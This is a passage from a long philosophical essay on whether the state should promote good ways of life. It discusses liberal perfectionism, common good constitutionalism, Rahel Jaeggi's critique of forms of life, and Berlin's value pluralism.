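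Wall nevertheless accepts a restricted neutrality. If there is no rational way to rank two ideals that people in a society actually follow, a state that promotes good lives should support them even-handedly. A council that thinks sport and theatre are both worthwhile, and sees no way to rank them, should not give the whole €1 million to the theatre. It could still favour both over casinos. On this view, the sports players would have a complaint if the council spent everything on plays, even if they didn't believe that the state should be neutral about all ways of life.

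In *Legitimacy, Unanimity, and Perfectionism* (2000), Joseph Chan defends a moderate perfectionism based on specific judgements. A council can judge that music or friendship improves a life without adopting a complete doctrine about God, human nature and the right order of all goods. People usually judge such things this way, and it keeps the state out of the deepest disagreements. Chan gives the example of a wise musician and a drug addict, whose lives nearly everyone would rank in the same order. In *Can Local Comparative Judgements Justify Moderate Perfectionism?* (2021), Kugelberg denies that agreement about such comparisons allows the state to act on perfectionist reasons.

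Even if it does, the comparisons people agree about are rarely the ones a council has to make. Piecemeal judgements are enough to justify having an arts budget, but they help much less in dividing it. Everyone may prefer the musician's life to the addict's, but that does not help councillors decide whether to spend €600,000 on a theatre or on youth football. Even when they agree that both are good, they must still decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

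Collis Tahzib's *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022) is more ambitious. Earlier perfectionists argued that the state may legitimately promote flourishing lives, whereas Tahzib makes doing so part of justice. He also wants to meet the demand for public justification. Mang's *Perfectionism, Public Reason, and Excellences* contrasts this approach with that of Raz and Wall, who rely on more comprehensive views of the good. Tahzib replaces Rawls's picture of society with one in which free and equal citizens also share the aim of living well, and he adapts the original position to fit it.

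Cécile Laborde, in *A perfectionist original position?* (2024), calls the result ingenious but unstable, and questions whether it can firmly secure equal basic liberties. If the people choosing the principles care about excellence, they may be tempted to give up some freedom for more excellence. Tahzib also borrows Rawls's strict ranking of principles, in which a lower one may never override a higher one, but he then has to explain why people who value excellence would accept it.

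Tahzib's arguments may also fail to give an acceptable reason to citizens who want fair rules from society but no shared pursuit of excellence. But Quong's arguments have the same problem with people who reject his account of a reasonable citizen.

### Grants, taxes and persuasion

A state grant to a theatre doesn't force anyone to attend, but taxpayers have to pay for it. Gerald Gaus argued that all exercise of political power, including taxation, is coercive, and that coercion must be justified to everyone subject to it. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* accepts that such policies involve indirect coercion, but argues that the state can justify it.

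Gaus is right that the sports player has to pay his €10 for the theatre. But the council is only compelling him to contribute to a way of life, not to live it, just as a state that taxes a pacifist to pay for the army doesn't make him a soldier. The player can still reasonably ask why he should pay.

A state can dictate how people live through subsidies and taxes, though, if they are large enough. Suppose the council cuts theatre tickets from €30 to €10. A resident who would rather play football loses little by declining the offer. But if the government pays €1,000 a month to parents who marry, and nothing to those who don't, a poor couple may have no realistic choice but to marry. A €500 tax on every football match would amount to a ban for most players. Whether a policy dictates how people live therefore depends partly on how much it costs them, relative to their income, to go on living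 as they do.

Like Quong, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that even small subsidies are manipulative. He adds that a state which deliberately changes the costs of people's options treats them as unable to judge those options on their merits. Sher replies that every government affects what its citizens want and what their choices cost, whether it means to or not. In his view, producing the same effects on purpose does not reduce citizens' autonomy further.

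That answers a worry about effects, but part of Waldron's complaint is about insult. If my neighbour's tree happens to block my view of a pub, I have no reason to resent it. I do if he planted it to keep me from drinking, even though the effect on my view is the same. Quong's charge of paternalism has a similar basis. Perfectionists reply that the state can expect adults to make mistakes without denying that they are capable of choosing well. The state also assumes that some citizens are mistaken when it enforces a disputed view of justice, and nobody thinks this treats them as children. The comparison helps, but someone who is wrong about justice may deprive another person of what he is owed, while the football player's mistake, if it is one, may harm only himself.

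The insult also depends on what the policy does. Wall distinguishes measures that protect people's ability to decide from measures that steer them towards particular pursuits. A rule that makes casinos display the odds leaves gamblers to draw their own conclusions, while a theatre subsidy favours one way of spending an evening. Ronald Dworkin thought people had a right to an ethical environment shaped by millions of free individual choices, not by majorities imposing their views through politics. But casinos and advertisers shape that environment too, with far more money than most residents have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that perfectionist measures might counteract such pressures and so make it easier for people to decide for themselves.

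Persuasion is the least coercive method, provided it is open. An advertisement that explains why the council values plays gives residents reasons they can examine and reject. Slipping praise of the theatre into advice presented as neutral would be manipulative. Even honest persuasion can pressure listeners who depend on the speaker, as a benefit claimant depends on an official, because disagreeing may be unwise.

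### Does promotion rank citizens?

Martha Nussbaum (2011), in *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism*, argues that perfectionism is disrespectful even when it coerces nobody. She describes perfectionist liberals as basing their political principles on disputed doctrines about value and the good life. Raz, one of her main targets, accepts that there are many good ways of life but bases his politics on autonomy. Some citizens think it is better to obey God or a religious superior than to direct their own lives. A state that followed Raz would therefore denigrate these citizens' deepest beliefs and, in her view, rank them below other citizens.

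Raz's state could leave a convent alone and protect the nuns from harassment, but it would still officially value self-direction above obedience. A nun's life could meet Raz's standard if she chose her vows herself and really could have done otherwise. But some believers think obedience would be right even for someone who had never had a choice, and Raz's state would have to hold that they are mistaken.

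The perfectionists' reply to Larmore, that a state can respect people while criticising their beliefs, works best where there is no history of contempt. A council that calls chess more rewarding than bingo does not lower anyone's standing. But if it praises Protestant ways of life in a town that used to exclude Catholics from public office, Catholics will take the praise to mean that they have a lower standing, however politely it is worded.

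Rawls thought self-respect depended on a secure conviction that one's plan of life was worth carrying out. An official who praises other people's plans may weaken that conviction. Wall answers that people also have an interest in *merited* self-respect, which requires a life that really is worthwhile as well as the belief that it is. Matthew Kramer, another perfectionist, adds that people can take pride in what their society achieves. A resident who never goes to the theatre may still be glad that the city has a good one. Many football players would not be, so the council would have to find out whether residents feel this pride before relying on Kramer's argument.

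Some forms of perfectionism rank people. Nietzsche thought the achievements of a few great individuals were what mattered. A milder version counts every life but gives extra weight to the highest achievements, so it may direct money towards the most gifted. Thomas Nagel wrote that no sound egalitarianism would let haute cuisine and exquisite houses disappear "just because not everyone can have them". In Raz's argument, by contrast, the people with the fewest worthwhile options have the strongest claim to new ones, so a poor district might get a library or a football pitch before an opera house.

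### Leaving it to civil society

In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, Will Kymlicka distinguishes state perfectionism from social perfectionism. He wants ideals of the good life to remain part of public life. Churches, clubs, critics and friends would argue for what they value and win or lose supporters, while the state protected everyone's freedom to join in. He recognises that some valuable options might die out, and suggests that the state could give tax credits to people who support cultural activities of their choice. The theatregoers could then direct public money to their theatre without the council having to decide that plays are good.

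Ordinary tax credits favour people with large incomes, who have more tax to reduce. The city could avoid this by giving every resident the same €10 credit, but that would again leave the theatre short of money. Somebody would also have to decide which groups qualify. If the credit covers theatres and football clubs but not casinos, the state is still judging what is good, though in much less detail than if it had chosen the plays.

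Chan also wants groups outside the state to help promote good lives. *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Wall, 2017) refers to Chan's distinction between state-centred and multi-centred perfectionism. In multi-centred perfectionism, the state is one of many supporters of good lives. This seems better than leaving the whole task to either the state or other groups. Officials are bad at promoting friendship, for instance, and a ministry that tried might do more harm than good, but they can keep open the parks and libraries where people meet. Some critics go further and doubt that any state is competent to promote any good. Perfectionists reply that a state that incompetent could hardly enforce justice either.

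### Common good constitutionalism and post-liberalism

In the United States, conservatives have made the most prominent recent arguments for a state that promotes the good. In March 2020 Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, published an essay in The Atlantic against *originalism*, the doctrine that judges should apply the Constitution according to its original meaning. He developed his alternative in *Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022). The University of Virginia School of Law reports that he takes the purposes of the state to be peace, justice and abundance, which he updates to health, safety and economic security.

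Raz and most liberals could accept that list, but Vermeule differs from Raz over power. ABA Journal's *Forget originalism; some conservatives back 'common-good constitutionalism,' its embrace of strong rule* quotes Vermeule as saying that the aim is "certainly not to maximize individual autonomy or to minimize the abuse of power". He wants rulers to have the power they need to rule well. In the Atlantic essay, he also wrote that people may come to thank a ruler whose laws they first experienced as coercive, because the laws will have changed what they want.

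Devlin accepted that the law could no longer rest on religious doctrines that citizens were free to disbelieve, so he looked to the convictions of a jury. Vermeule appeals to a classical tradition of natural law, whose proponents claim to identify what is really good for people, whatever a jury thinks. Kleven (2024), in *A Critique of Adrian Vermeule's Common Good Constitutionalism*, suggests that Vermeule's book, though not openly religious, promotes a version of natural law that supports orthodox Catholic teaching. Some critics share Vermeule's starting point. In *Recovering Classical Legal Constitutionalism*, Jeffrey Pojanowski and Kevin Walsh, who also work in the natural law tradition, criticise his use of it. An article in Law & Liberty reports James Stoner's objection that the common law's concern for individual rights belongs to the classical tradition and is not a liberal addition.

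Patrick Deneen, a political theorist at the University of Notre Dame, argues in *Why Liberalism Failed* (2018) that liberalism has detached people from family, place and custom and made them dependent on the market and the state. In *Regime Change* (2023) he calls for a new elite that would serve the common good, and for using "Machiavellian means" to achieve "Aristotelian ends". This outlook, known as *post-liberalism*, overlaps with *integralism*, the Catholic view that political power should serve people's spiritual end as the Church understands it. But Müller (2025) points out that many post-liberals reject integralism.

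Deneen is right that individual choices can destroy options people value, as when young people leave the religious village. Raz's theory gives the state a reason to respond, for example by keeping the village school open. But Raz wants the young to be able to leave, and Deneen's new elite, with its Machiavellian methods, would be poorly suited to protecting that freedom. Even a state that pursues Aristotelian ends needs some way to remove leaders who misjudge them.

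*The Theory, Born at Harvard, That Could Remake Right-Wing Jurisprudence* (Gao and Shek, 2025) reports that the theory has begun to reach American courts, but that its hold on elite law schools is tenuous and scholars are divided over its prospects. Conservatives also disagree about it. In Reason, Damon Root quotes the Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett as saying she does not like it. A critical opinion article from Baptist News Global reports that in July 2025 Vermeule complained in The New York Times that lower-court lawsuits interfered with President Trump's ability to govern, and argues that his theory gives the president legal cover to defy the courts. Campbell (2026), in *Constitutionalism and the Common Good*, also wants to revive the common good, but as the American Founders understood it, as a principle that guided and constrained ordinary politics and opposed political tribalism.

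Vermeule's reasoning could justify much stricter divorce laws than Raz's. A government that followed Raz might pay for counselling and make it easier for couples to afford a home together, while still allowing divorce. A government that followed Vermeule in expecting citizens to be grateful later could make divorce very difficult, on the theory that couples would learn to value permanence. Some probably would, but their gratitude would be weak evidence that the law was right, because the law would have shaped their wishes and kept them from finding out what life was like after leaving.

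## Can a way of life be criticised from within?

Vermeule would use natural law to judge whether a strict divorce law had improved couples' lives, and Raz would use autonomy. Jaeggi tries to judge such changes without an account of what is good for people. She starts from the problems people run into when they live by their own norms, and asks how they deal with them. In her view, a change is for the better if it solves a problem people could not solve before and leaves them more able to notice and correct their next mistake.

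### Practices and the problems they answer

Jaeggi's theory begins with the practices that make up a form of life and the attitudes that make sense of them. In *Kann man (intime) Lebensformen bewerten?*, Laux includes dinner, changing nappies and sex among the practices of the family. Dinner is a family practice because the people at the table expect to talk and spend time together, whereas lodgers could eat the same meal in the same kitchen without expecting either. People are born into such practices, but the practices last only as long as somebody carries them on, and people can change them as they do so.

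Practices also have their own standards. If parents feed their children on time but never talk to them, the household may run smoothly, yet most of us would say it isn't working as a family. Jaeggi concludes that whether a human practice functions is always a question of how well it functions, and we can't tell how well without some idea of what the practice is for.

She then describes forms of life as attempts to solve problems, which are seldom problems of bare survival. An orphanage can keep children alive, but people expect a family to bring up children who feel loved and can eventually leave. What counts as a problem depends on such expectations. A couple who married for love will see a lack of love as a defect in their marriage, while a couple who married to join two farms may not.

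Finally, Jaeggi says that a form of life involves a claim to be a good solution to its problems. People usually make this claim implicitly, by treating their way of life as fitting, teaching it to their children and frowning on neighbours who live differently. They can turn out to be wrong by standards they already hold. As Hedrick explains, Jaeggi criticises a form of life for not working, rather than for failing to live up to the ideals its members profess.

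According to *Oppressive Forms of Life* (2024), Jaeggi counts a difficulty as a crisis only if people have trouble with their whole way of handling problems and the norms they live by turn out to be impossible to fulfil. The trouble may begin outside their way of life. The contraceptive pill, for example, came from laboratories, but it became a problem for Catholic marriage because of what Catholics believed about the purpose of sex.

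### Three criticisms of early capitalism

Jaeggi distinguishes three ways of criticising a society and adopts one, *immanent criticism*. It starts from problems and contradictions in a practice's own norms and aims to transform both the norms and the practice. Laux illustrates it with early capitalist society, which promised freedom and equality but produced much unfreedom and inequality.

Suppose a man works thirteen hours a day in an English cotton mill around 1840. He and the mill owner made a contract as free men, and either may refuse to renew it.

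*External criticism* judges the mill by a standard that does not depend on what the people in it believe. In 1891 Pope Leo XIII wrote that employers had laid a yoke little better than slavery on the working poor. Someone who condemns these conditions because God gave every worker dignity is an external critic, and so is a utilitarian who condemns them because they ruin workers' lungs. External critics can criticise any society, but a mill owner who rejects their premises can ignore them. They also have not explained why a society so proud of its freedom treated workers this way.

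*Internal criticism* holds people to the values they profess. Until 1875 an English worker who broke his contract could go to prison, while an employer who broke it generally owed only money. An internal critic would say that people who believe in equality before the law should treat worker and employer alike. Once Parliament had done this, she would have no further complaint on that score, however poor the worker remained. She would also have no grounds to criticise a society that openly believed in hierarchy and lived accordingly.

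An immanent critic still finds fault with a society when everyone obeys its rules. Even then, a mill hand can refuse the owner's terms only by going hungry, while the owner can replace him the same day. Laux attributes this to how the society understands its own norms. It takes freedom to mean independence, so it does nothing about the ways people depend on each other, and it takes equality to mean having the same legal rights. Understood this way, the norms help produce the subjection they were supposed to end.

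The remedy is to change the norms along with the practice. Freedom has to include some real power to refuse, and equality some share of the means to live. Trade unions, shorter hours and unemployment insurance are all steps towards this. They limit what the owner called his freedom, but the worker can say they give him more of what his society promised. The critic has changed what freedom and equality mean without importing a new value.

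This argument depends on a claim about causes. A defender of free markets might say that the worker was poor because industry was still unproductive, and that growth would raise his wages without any change in the idea of freedom. The critic has to show that the arrangement itself keeps people dependent. Hedrick notes that Jaeggi repeatedly uses Hegel's discussion of poverty for this purpose. Hegel saw that market society expects people to live by their work but regularly leaves some without any. Charity would feed them without letting them earn their living, and work provided by the state, he thought, would add to the surplus of goods that cost them their jobs. Many economists would dispute the claim about state-provided work, so an immanent critic has to defend the economics as well as identify the contradiction.

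### When is a change an improvement?

A contradiction can usually be resolved in several ways. Mill owners could have resolved theirs by giving up the talk of equality. Jaeggi therefore needs to say which changes are improvements. She can't do this by scoring the old and new ways of life on a fixed list of problems, because the problems change too. For example, the couple who married to join their farms and the couple who married for love are trying to do different things.

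Her solution is to judge how people got from one to the other. A successful form of life, she says, is one we can understand as the result of a successful transformation. She draws on three philosophers to work this out. From Alasdair MacIntyre she takes the idea that people who have learned something can tell a story about why the old way once seemed reasonable and why it failed. Such stories are easy to invent, so she adds Hegel's requirement that the new way fix the particular failure of the old one, using resources the old one already contained. Hegel's view of marriage is an example. He described marriage as a bond in which two people become freer together, yet he put the husband in charge. Later reformers could use the first idea to reject the husband's authority while keeping the bond.

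The third philosopher, the American pragmatist John Dewey, thought of solving problems as experimental learning. For Jaeggi, people who learn in this way deal with the situation in front of them and also get better at dealing with situations in general. A law that shortens the working day deals with the immediate situation. If the law also lets workers organise and creates inspectors who publish their findings, people will hear about the next problem sooner.

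Ideology prevents this kind of learning. Suppose people in a mill town believe that anyone without work must be lazy. They will take each man who loses his job as confirmation, and no amount of unemployment will make them doubt the way they have organised work. Koppetsch's couple did something similar when they attributed the woman's extra laundry to her high standards. That explanation kept them from learning what the experience should have taught them. Laux thinks the central feature of ideology, in Jaeggi's sense, is that it hides the fact that people have made their way of life and could change it.

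### Neither abstinent nor dictatorial

Jaeggi calls some ways of life better solutions than others, so she is not practising ethical abstinence. But she also does not want "a relapse into premodern paternalism", a phrase Susen quotes, and her theory gives her better grounds for rejecting paternalism than the modesty of her preface does.

Jaeggi thinks that people who change their way of living act on a guess about how it will turn out, and can judge only in retrospect whether they were right. Nobody can therefore certify a way of life in advance and require everyone to adopt it. She also regards forms of life as experiments that compete to be the better solution for now. Since people in different places and periods face different problems, more than one line of development may succeed. She wants politics to encourage public argument about these experiments and to provide conditions in which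 people can solve their problems.

This helps answer the official who admits that he doesn't know the best way to live but wants to ban a bad one. If he outlaws households with several partners, the people in them can no longer find out what works, and nobody else can learn from them. But this gives him only a reason for caution and doesn't rule out a ban. After fifty years he might say that there is now enough evidence, and Jaeggi has no principle that would rule out the ban from the start, as Habermas's rights would.

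Retrospective judgement also has a drawback, because a parliament that has to vote on nursery hours this spring cannot wait a generation to see how the policy turns out. And a government that has made people miserable can always ask for more time. Jaeggi's best answer is to ask whether people are free to report the misery and whether the government would change course if they did. We can check both now, before we know the outcome.

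### Are the standards moral after all?

Laux regards Jaeggi's final standard, people's freedom to shape their way of life together, as a moral one. A group cannot determine its own life if its members are unfree, or if some are much freer than others, so Jaeggi arrives at equal freedom for everyone. Habermas came to the same conclusion by asking what people owe to one another. Laux also finds that both philosophers judge procedures instead of prescribing a way of life, and that both worry about what blocks discussion.

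Jaeggi could reply that she reaches this standard by a different argument. She values freedom because people who cannot question their practices are bad at solving problems, which would give even a selfish ruling class some reason to care about it. Her method can also find faults where nobody has violated anyone's rights. Two spouses with equal rights may both be exhausted by a work ethic that was supposed to fulfil them. Jaeggi's questions might help identify what has gone wrong for them, which Habermas's test does not do. Laux largely accepts this, and thinks a follower of Habermas could use many of her tools. He seems right that the final standard is moral, but her method can still do much that this standard alone could not.

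Gädeke (2014), in *Gerechtigkeit, Rationalität und das gute Leben* ("Justice, rationality and the good life"), has nearly the opposite worry. Jaeggi set out to defend ethical argument about how to live, but Gädeke thinks that judging forms of life by how rationally people transform them risks reducing ethical reasons to the ability to solve problems. People who disagree about marriage want to know whether lifelong fidelity is worth the sacrifice, and the claim that societies should be good at learning does little to answer that.

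Jaeggi would answer that solving a problem well already involves ethical judgement, as in the silent family whose meals arrive on time. This answer works for examining a particular practice, but less well for her general standard, in which she deliberately specifies little about what families or jobs should be like. The people having the argument must supply the ethical content themselves, so they learn more from her theory about how to argue than about what to conclude.

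Gädeke adds that liberals already criticise the structures in which people live. Rawls made the basic structure of society the subject of his theory of justice, and later theorists of justice have gone further. At the end of her book, Jaeggi suggests that the liberal habit of setting aside questions of the good life might itself result from failed learning. Gädeke points out that liberals are still arguing about what a theory of justice should include. It is hard to say when a tradition that keeps correcting itself has stopped learning, and Jaeggi gives no test for this.

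### Finding the contradiction

Hedrick's example is the opioid epidemic in the rural United States. Perhaps small-town life has a contradiction that makes it impossible to live well there. Perhaps the contradiction is instead in a pharmaceutical industry run for profit, which harmed the towns as a side effect. Or there may be no contradiction, only bad public policy that these towns were poorly equipped to survive. Hegel could place each problem within a single social whole, but Jaeggi thinks that many loosely connected forms of life overlap, so her theory does not make it easy to choose among these explanations.

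Hedrick declines to call this a weakness, because the difficulty may lie in the world rather than in the theory. Critics can disagree about where a real contradiction lies, just as doctors can disagree about what disease a patient has. The choice still matters in practice, because the first diagnosis calls for changes in how people in the towns live and work, and the second for changes in how companies sell drugs. A critic who chooses wrongly may blame people's way of life for harm that somebody else did to them.

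Hedrick also doubts that immanent criticism can take people far beyond their present norms. If paid work has become insecure and pointless, one response is to imagine a society in which nobody looks to a job for self-worth. He thinks this skips the problem of how to fix paid work, whereas Jaeggi wants people to work through it. She might reply that people could reach the same society step by step, as each reform of employment failed to give them the security and respect they expected. If so, there is no sharp line between transforming a norm and abandoning it, and the complaint that her criticism is too timid is weaker.

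Some critics object that Jaeggi treats forms of life as things, each with its own boundaries and problems. Suppose a couple in Berlin both work full time and hire a live-in nanny from abroad, who has left her own two children with their grandmother. This solves the childcare problem if the form of life is the couple's family, but moves it to another country if the form of life also includes the nanny's family. Jaeggi does not say where to draw the boundary. The family cannot settle the question either, because only the individual parents, nanny, grandmother and children have views, and some of them have far more say than others. These critics argue that one should ask whose needs count in the arrangement, who sets its terms and who gets credit for contributing.

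Laux quotes Jaeggi as saying that forms of life are variable connections of practices, not closed wholes, and Jaeggi allows smaller ones to fit inside larger ones. She could therefore let the problem determine the boundary of a form of life, and include everyone whose work or sacrifice the solution depends on. That would include the nanny's children and bring Jaeggi close to Habermas again, since his test for moral norms covers everyone affected.

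### Whose problem is it?

*Oppressive Forms of Life* considers societies in which the people who lose out also have less influence over what counts as a problem. A traditional family may promise to support every member according to need, while the men get most of the support. If a wife complains, her husband can dismiss her as difficult, and because each wife is alone in her house, nobody notices that they all have the same complaint. In other cases, unlike the nanny, who knows that she misses her children, the women lack the words for what is wrong and think of it as personal unhappiness. Either way, the family never reaches a crisis in Jaeggi's sense, because a crisis requires people to recognise that their way of life is failing, and those with the most authority see nothing wrong.

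This is a serious difficulty for a method that takes its standards from inside. The article offers several replies on Jaeggi's behalf. Oppressive arrangements may be unstable because they waste what the excluded people know, though some have lasted for centuries. Most modern families and workplaces also belong to a larger society that claims to value individual freedom, and their members can appeal to that value. Another reply is that a norm must be something anyone can get wrong. If the husband could never be wrong about what the family is for, its purpose would be whatever he said and would not be a norm for anyone. So if there is a norm, other members must have some standing to correct him.

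According to the article, these replies are not enough, even together. Critics can then either side openly with the oppressed and stop trying to convince everyone, or ask what the excluded people would object to if they had the information, words and standing they now lack. The second option seems better, because a critic who only takes sides has no answer when two badly treated groups disagree. But it relies on imagining a discussion among equals, of a kind that may not exist anywhere in the society being criticised.

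Buril and Pinzani (2021), in *For an immanent critique of a neoliberal form of life*, would begin with suffering instead of unsolved problems. They describe neoliberalism as a way of life as well as an economic policy, and say it teaches people to regard success as entirely their own achievement. It has solved problems very effectively for part of the world's population, but they argue that it is wrong because it makes people suffer. In their view, suffering is enough to show that something is wrong, and the critic can then look for its causes.

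Their proposal has the advantage of starting from suffering, which can occur before anyone in authority calls it a problem. But people may mistake the cause of their suffering, as when an exhausted employee thinks she is weak. Nor does all suffering count against a way of life. A landowner may grieve when his serfs go free, and parents suffer when a grown-up child leaves home. To decide which pain is evidence of a defect, we need an account of what the practice was supposed to do, which Jaeggi provides. She should accept suffering as a reason to investigate, even when nobody in the form of life has yet described it as a problem.

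People can easily use Jaeggi's ideas against those with less power, as a 2014 editorial in the German philosophy magazine *Hohe Luft* showed. Hark (2014), in *Die Möglichkeit, „zugleich Nein zur einen und Ja zur anderen Lebensweise zu sagen“* ("The possibility of saying no to one way of life and yes to another"), describes the editorial, which was headlined "One may criticise forms of life". In it, Tobias Hürter and Thomas Vašek cited Jaeggi and argued that gay people who made demands on the state would have to accept criticism of how they lived, and that to criticise people is to take them seriously.

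Hark replies that others have criticised gay people's way of life ever since homosexuality became a recognised category. German law criminalised gay men, and gay people themselves had little part in the discussion. She would consider them fully part of society when they could help to judge forms of life and heterosexual ones came under the same scrutiny. One could then ask whether a certain kind of partnership, whatever the sex of the partners, solves the problem that people want partnership to solve.

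Hark knows that Jaeggi would not share the editorial's conclusion. The editorial adopts her view that ways of life may be criticised but leaves out her method, which would have started from the difficulties gay couples actually had, many of them caused by the law. Still, Hark has identified a gap in Jaeggi's theory. Jaeggi acknowledges that political and economic power shapes forms of life but does not pursue the point. Hark also doubts that people have enough opportunity for the collective learning Jaeggi hopes for when they mostly hear that their troubles are private risks. Before anyone criticises a way of life, it seems reasonable to ask whether the people who live it can reply and criticise their critics in turn.

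### Can a religion learn?

Religion appears in Jaeggi's book mainly as an example of failure. Weichlein (2018), in *„Jeder macht seins, und ich mach’ meins?“* ("Everyone does their own thing, and I do mine?"), mentions Jaeggi's use of the film *The White Ribbon* and her remark that many of us have no use for the Catholic idea of chastity. Jaeggi says we have stopped using the word to think about how to live, rather than arguing for unchaste lives.

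Weichlein, a Catholic priest, grants that some believers refuse to learn. But he points out that people often turn to religion because of a crisis, that much of the Bible is a story of liberation and change, and that the Greek word for a disciple means a learner. The prophets and Jesus criticised their religion from within. He also reads Pope Francis's 2016 letter on the family as replacing the language of chastity with that of respect. He overstates this, because the letter still recommends chastity in a passage on preparing couples for marriage. The Church's acceptance of religious freedom, which he mentions in a note, is a better example. The Church changed its position and defended the change as a development of its own tradition, which is close to what Jaeggi means by learning.

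Jaeggi's theory can easily accommodate this, and Weichlein uses it himself to tell living traditions from rigid ones. A harder case is a community that knows it could live differently and has decided not to keep reopening the question. A monk may have thought for years before taking a vow of obedience, and he takes it partly in order to stop reconsidering. Jaeggi could say that he is free as long as he can leave and the order can reform its rule. The monk might agree that this describes his legal position but deny that his life is good because it is open to revision.

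### Progress and colonialism

Jaeggi describes social change as learning, which commits her to saying that some societies have made progress. In *The End of Progress* (2016), the American philosopher Amy Allen attacked the use of this idea in critical theory. She argued that Habermas and Honneth justify their norms partly by treating European modernity as the result of a historical learning process. Colonial powers had made a similar claim when they said they were educating peoples they called backward. Allen distinguishes the hope that things might improve, which she does not reject, from the belief that our own society is already more advanced than others.

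The philosopher Robin Celikates has raised a related doubt about Jaeggi. According to Buril and Pinzani, he denies that apartheid was an attempt to solve the problem of social cooperation in South Africa, or that it ended because white oppressors gradually realised there were more rational solutions. He also worries that talk of progress can hide wrongs that have survived. For example, people who are sure that humanity has learned to reject slavery may overlook forced labour today, or the resemblance between slavery and some prison work in the United States.

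Jaeggi took up these questions in *Progress and Regression* (German 2023, English 2025). She denies that history moves towards a goal or that progress is unstoppable. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, she thinks of progress mainly as movement *from* a bad situation rather than *towards* a known destination. A doctor can tell that a patient has recovered from pneumonia without a picture of perfect health. She sees regression as more than a return to the past. It happens when people fail to deal with a crisis because something prevents them from learning from it.

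This is a good answer to the crudest colonial story, because if there is no destination, nobody can be closer to it. Her standard even counts against colonial rule, which took away people's power to solve their problems in their own way and taught the rulers to ignore what their subjects told them. But this does not fully answer Allen, who could ask, as could the monk, why the ability to revise one's practices should be the measure for everyone. Jaeggi can say that every society meets unexpected problems and so needs this ability to some degree. That is plausible, but it does not show that more of it is always better.

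The people who suffered under apartheid already knew it was wrong. If South Africa learned anything, it was because they forced the government to act on that knowledge. Jaeggi can allow for this, since she thinks moral progress depends on wider changes in institutions and practices, not only on changes in what people believe. But calling the process "learning" understates the conflict it involved, including strikes, sanctions and imprisonment.

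In the new book, Jaeggi also takes up Marx's remark that owning another person would seem tasteless in a higher form of society. She interprets it to mean that slavery has become unintelligible to us, a kind of category mistake. Even readers who agree with most of the book have found this odd. We understand what a slave owner wants and how he gets it. If a minister proposed to enslave part of the population, we would be horrified because we knew exactly what he meant. Our horror rests on a shared conviction about what a decent life with other people rules out, and that conviction includes more about the good life than a theory of learning can supply.

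## Does a plurality of values support neutrality?

Someone can be certain that slavery is wrong and still think that people live well in many different ways. Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas who did most to make value pluralism well known, held both views. Many of his readers have thought that the second view supports a liberal state. They reason that if no way of life is best, the state has no business choosing one for us. Several philosophers who share Berlin's view of values reject this inference.

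### What Berlin claimed

Berlin gave value pluralism its best-known statement in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his inaugural lecture of 1958. He attacked the old belief that all real goods must fit together in some perfect life or society. William Galston, in *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism* (2005), quotes his reply that nothing guarantees such a harmony, and that ordinary life makes us choose "between ends equally ultimate". Alan Ryan, in The New York Review of Books, illustrates the idea with a military hero and an ascetic monk. Both have real virtues, but nobody can fully live both lives.

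Berlin's pluralism differs from relativism. He thought the hero's courage and the monk's humility were both objectively good, whereas a relativist thinks each is good only by the standards of people who admire it. Galston, an American political theorist who builds on Berlin, also says the difference between good and bad is objective. He lists some great evils of human life, including tyranny, genocide, cruelty and humiliation, and mass starvation. Slavery would come under more than one of these.

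Pluralism about values is also different from scepticism about them. Suppose a government could end a civil war by pardoning soldiers who had massacred villagers. Its ministers may be quite sure that peace is good and that murderers deserve punishment. Their choice is hard because they know both things but cannot act on both. John Gray says in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that the starkest conflicts between values involve no uncertainty about what is good.

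### Pluralism and disagreement

Pluralism is also different from the fact that people disagree. As Gray points out, the hero and the monk need not disagree about anything, since each may think the other's life is a good one and still live differently. The terminology makes the two easier to confuse because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), writers use "value pluralism" both for a theory of moral values and for a political view about how far governments may restrict people's freedom.

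In *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, Larmore (1994) separates pluralism from reasonable disagreement because he thinks liberalism needs only the second. A nun might believe that union with God is the highest good and that everything else is good only as far as it leads there. If Berlin's pluralism is true, she is wrong, and so were Plato and Aristotle, who thought one kind of life was best for human beings. Pluralism is therefore another disputed doctrine about value. To accept reasonable disagreement, the starting point Larmore shares with Rawls, the nun has to accept only that intelligent and sincere people go on disagreeing about such things, including whether Berlin was right.

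So a state that justified its neutrality by value pluralism would not be neutral in its reasons. It would be telling the nun to leave her neighbours alone because her theology is false. Galston accepts that his theory is comprehensive in Rawls's sense, but he denies that this insults the nun. He thinks a state shows disrespect when it silences dissenters, not when it declares a truth that some citizens reject. He points out that new American citizens swear loyalty to the Constitution, not the Declaration of Independence with its "self-evident" truths. This fairly answers the charge of disrespect, but it gives up neutrality of justification, so the most Galston can get from pluralism is a state that leaves people free for a reason many of them do not share.

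### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Berlin's evidence for pluralism was everyday experience, above all the sense that we lose something whichever way we choose. But a feeling of loss doesn't show that two options have no ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate even though she clearly prefers the vanilla.

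Joseph Raz had a better argument, which philosophers now call the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose a woman could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist.

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The same legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
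4. So the two original careers are not equally good either.

Anything better than one of two equal things must also be better than the other. If two identical flats each cost €900 a month, a €20 discount on one would settle the choice. A small pay rise does not settle the choice between law and music, so the two careers are not equal. Raz called such options *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

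Some philosophers accept the example but explain it differently. One career may be better, they suggest, but the woman can't tell because she knows too little about her future. If so, there may be a best way to live, and the case for leaving her alone depends on ignorance, as the sceptic's did. Others, including John Broome, think the comparison is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, however carefully we count their hairs, and it may likewise be indeterminate which career is better.

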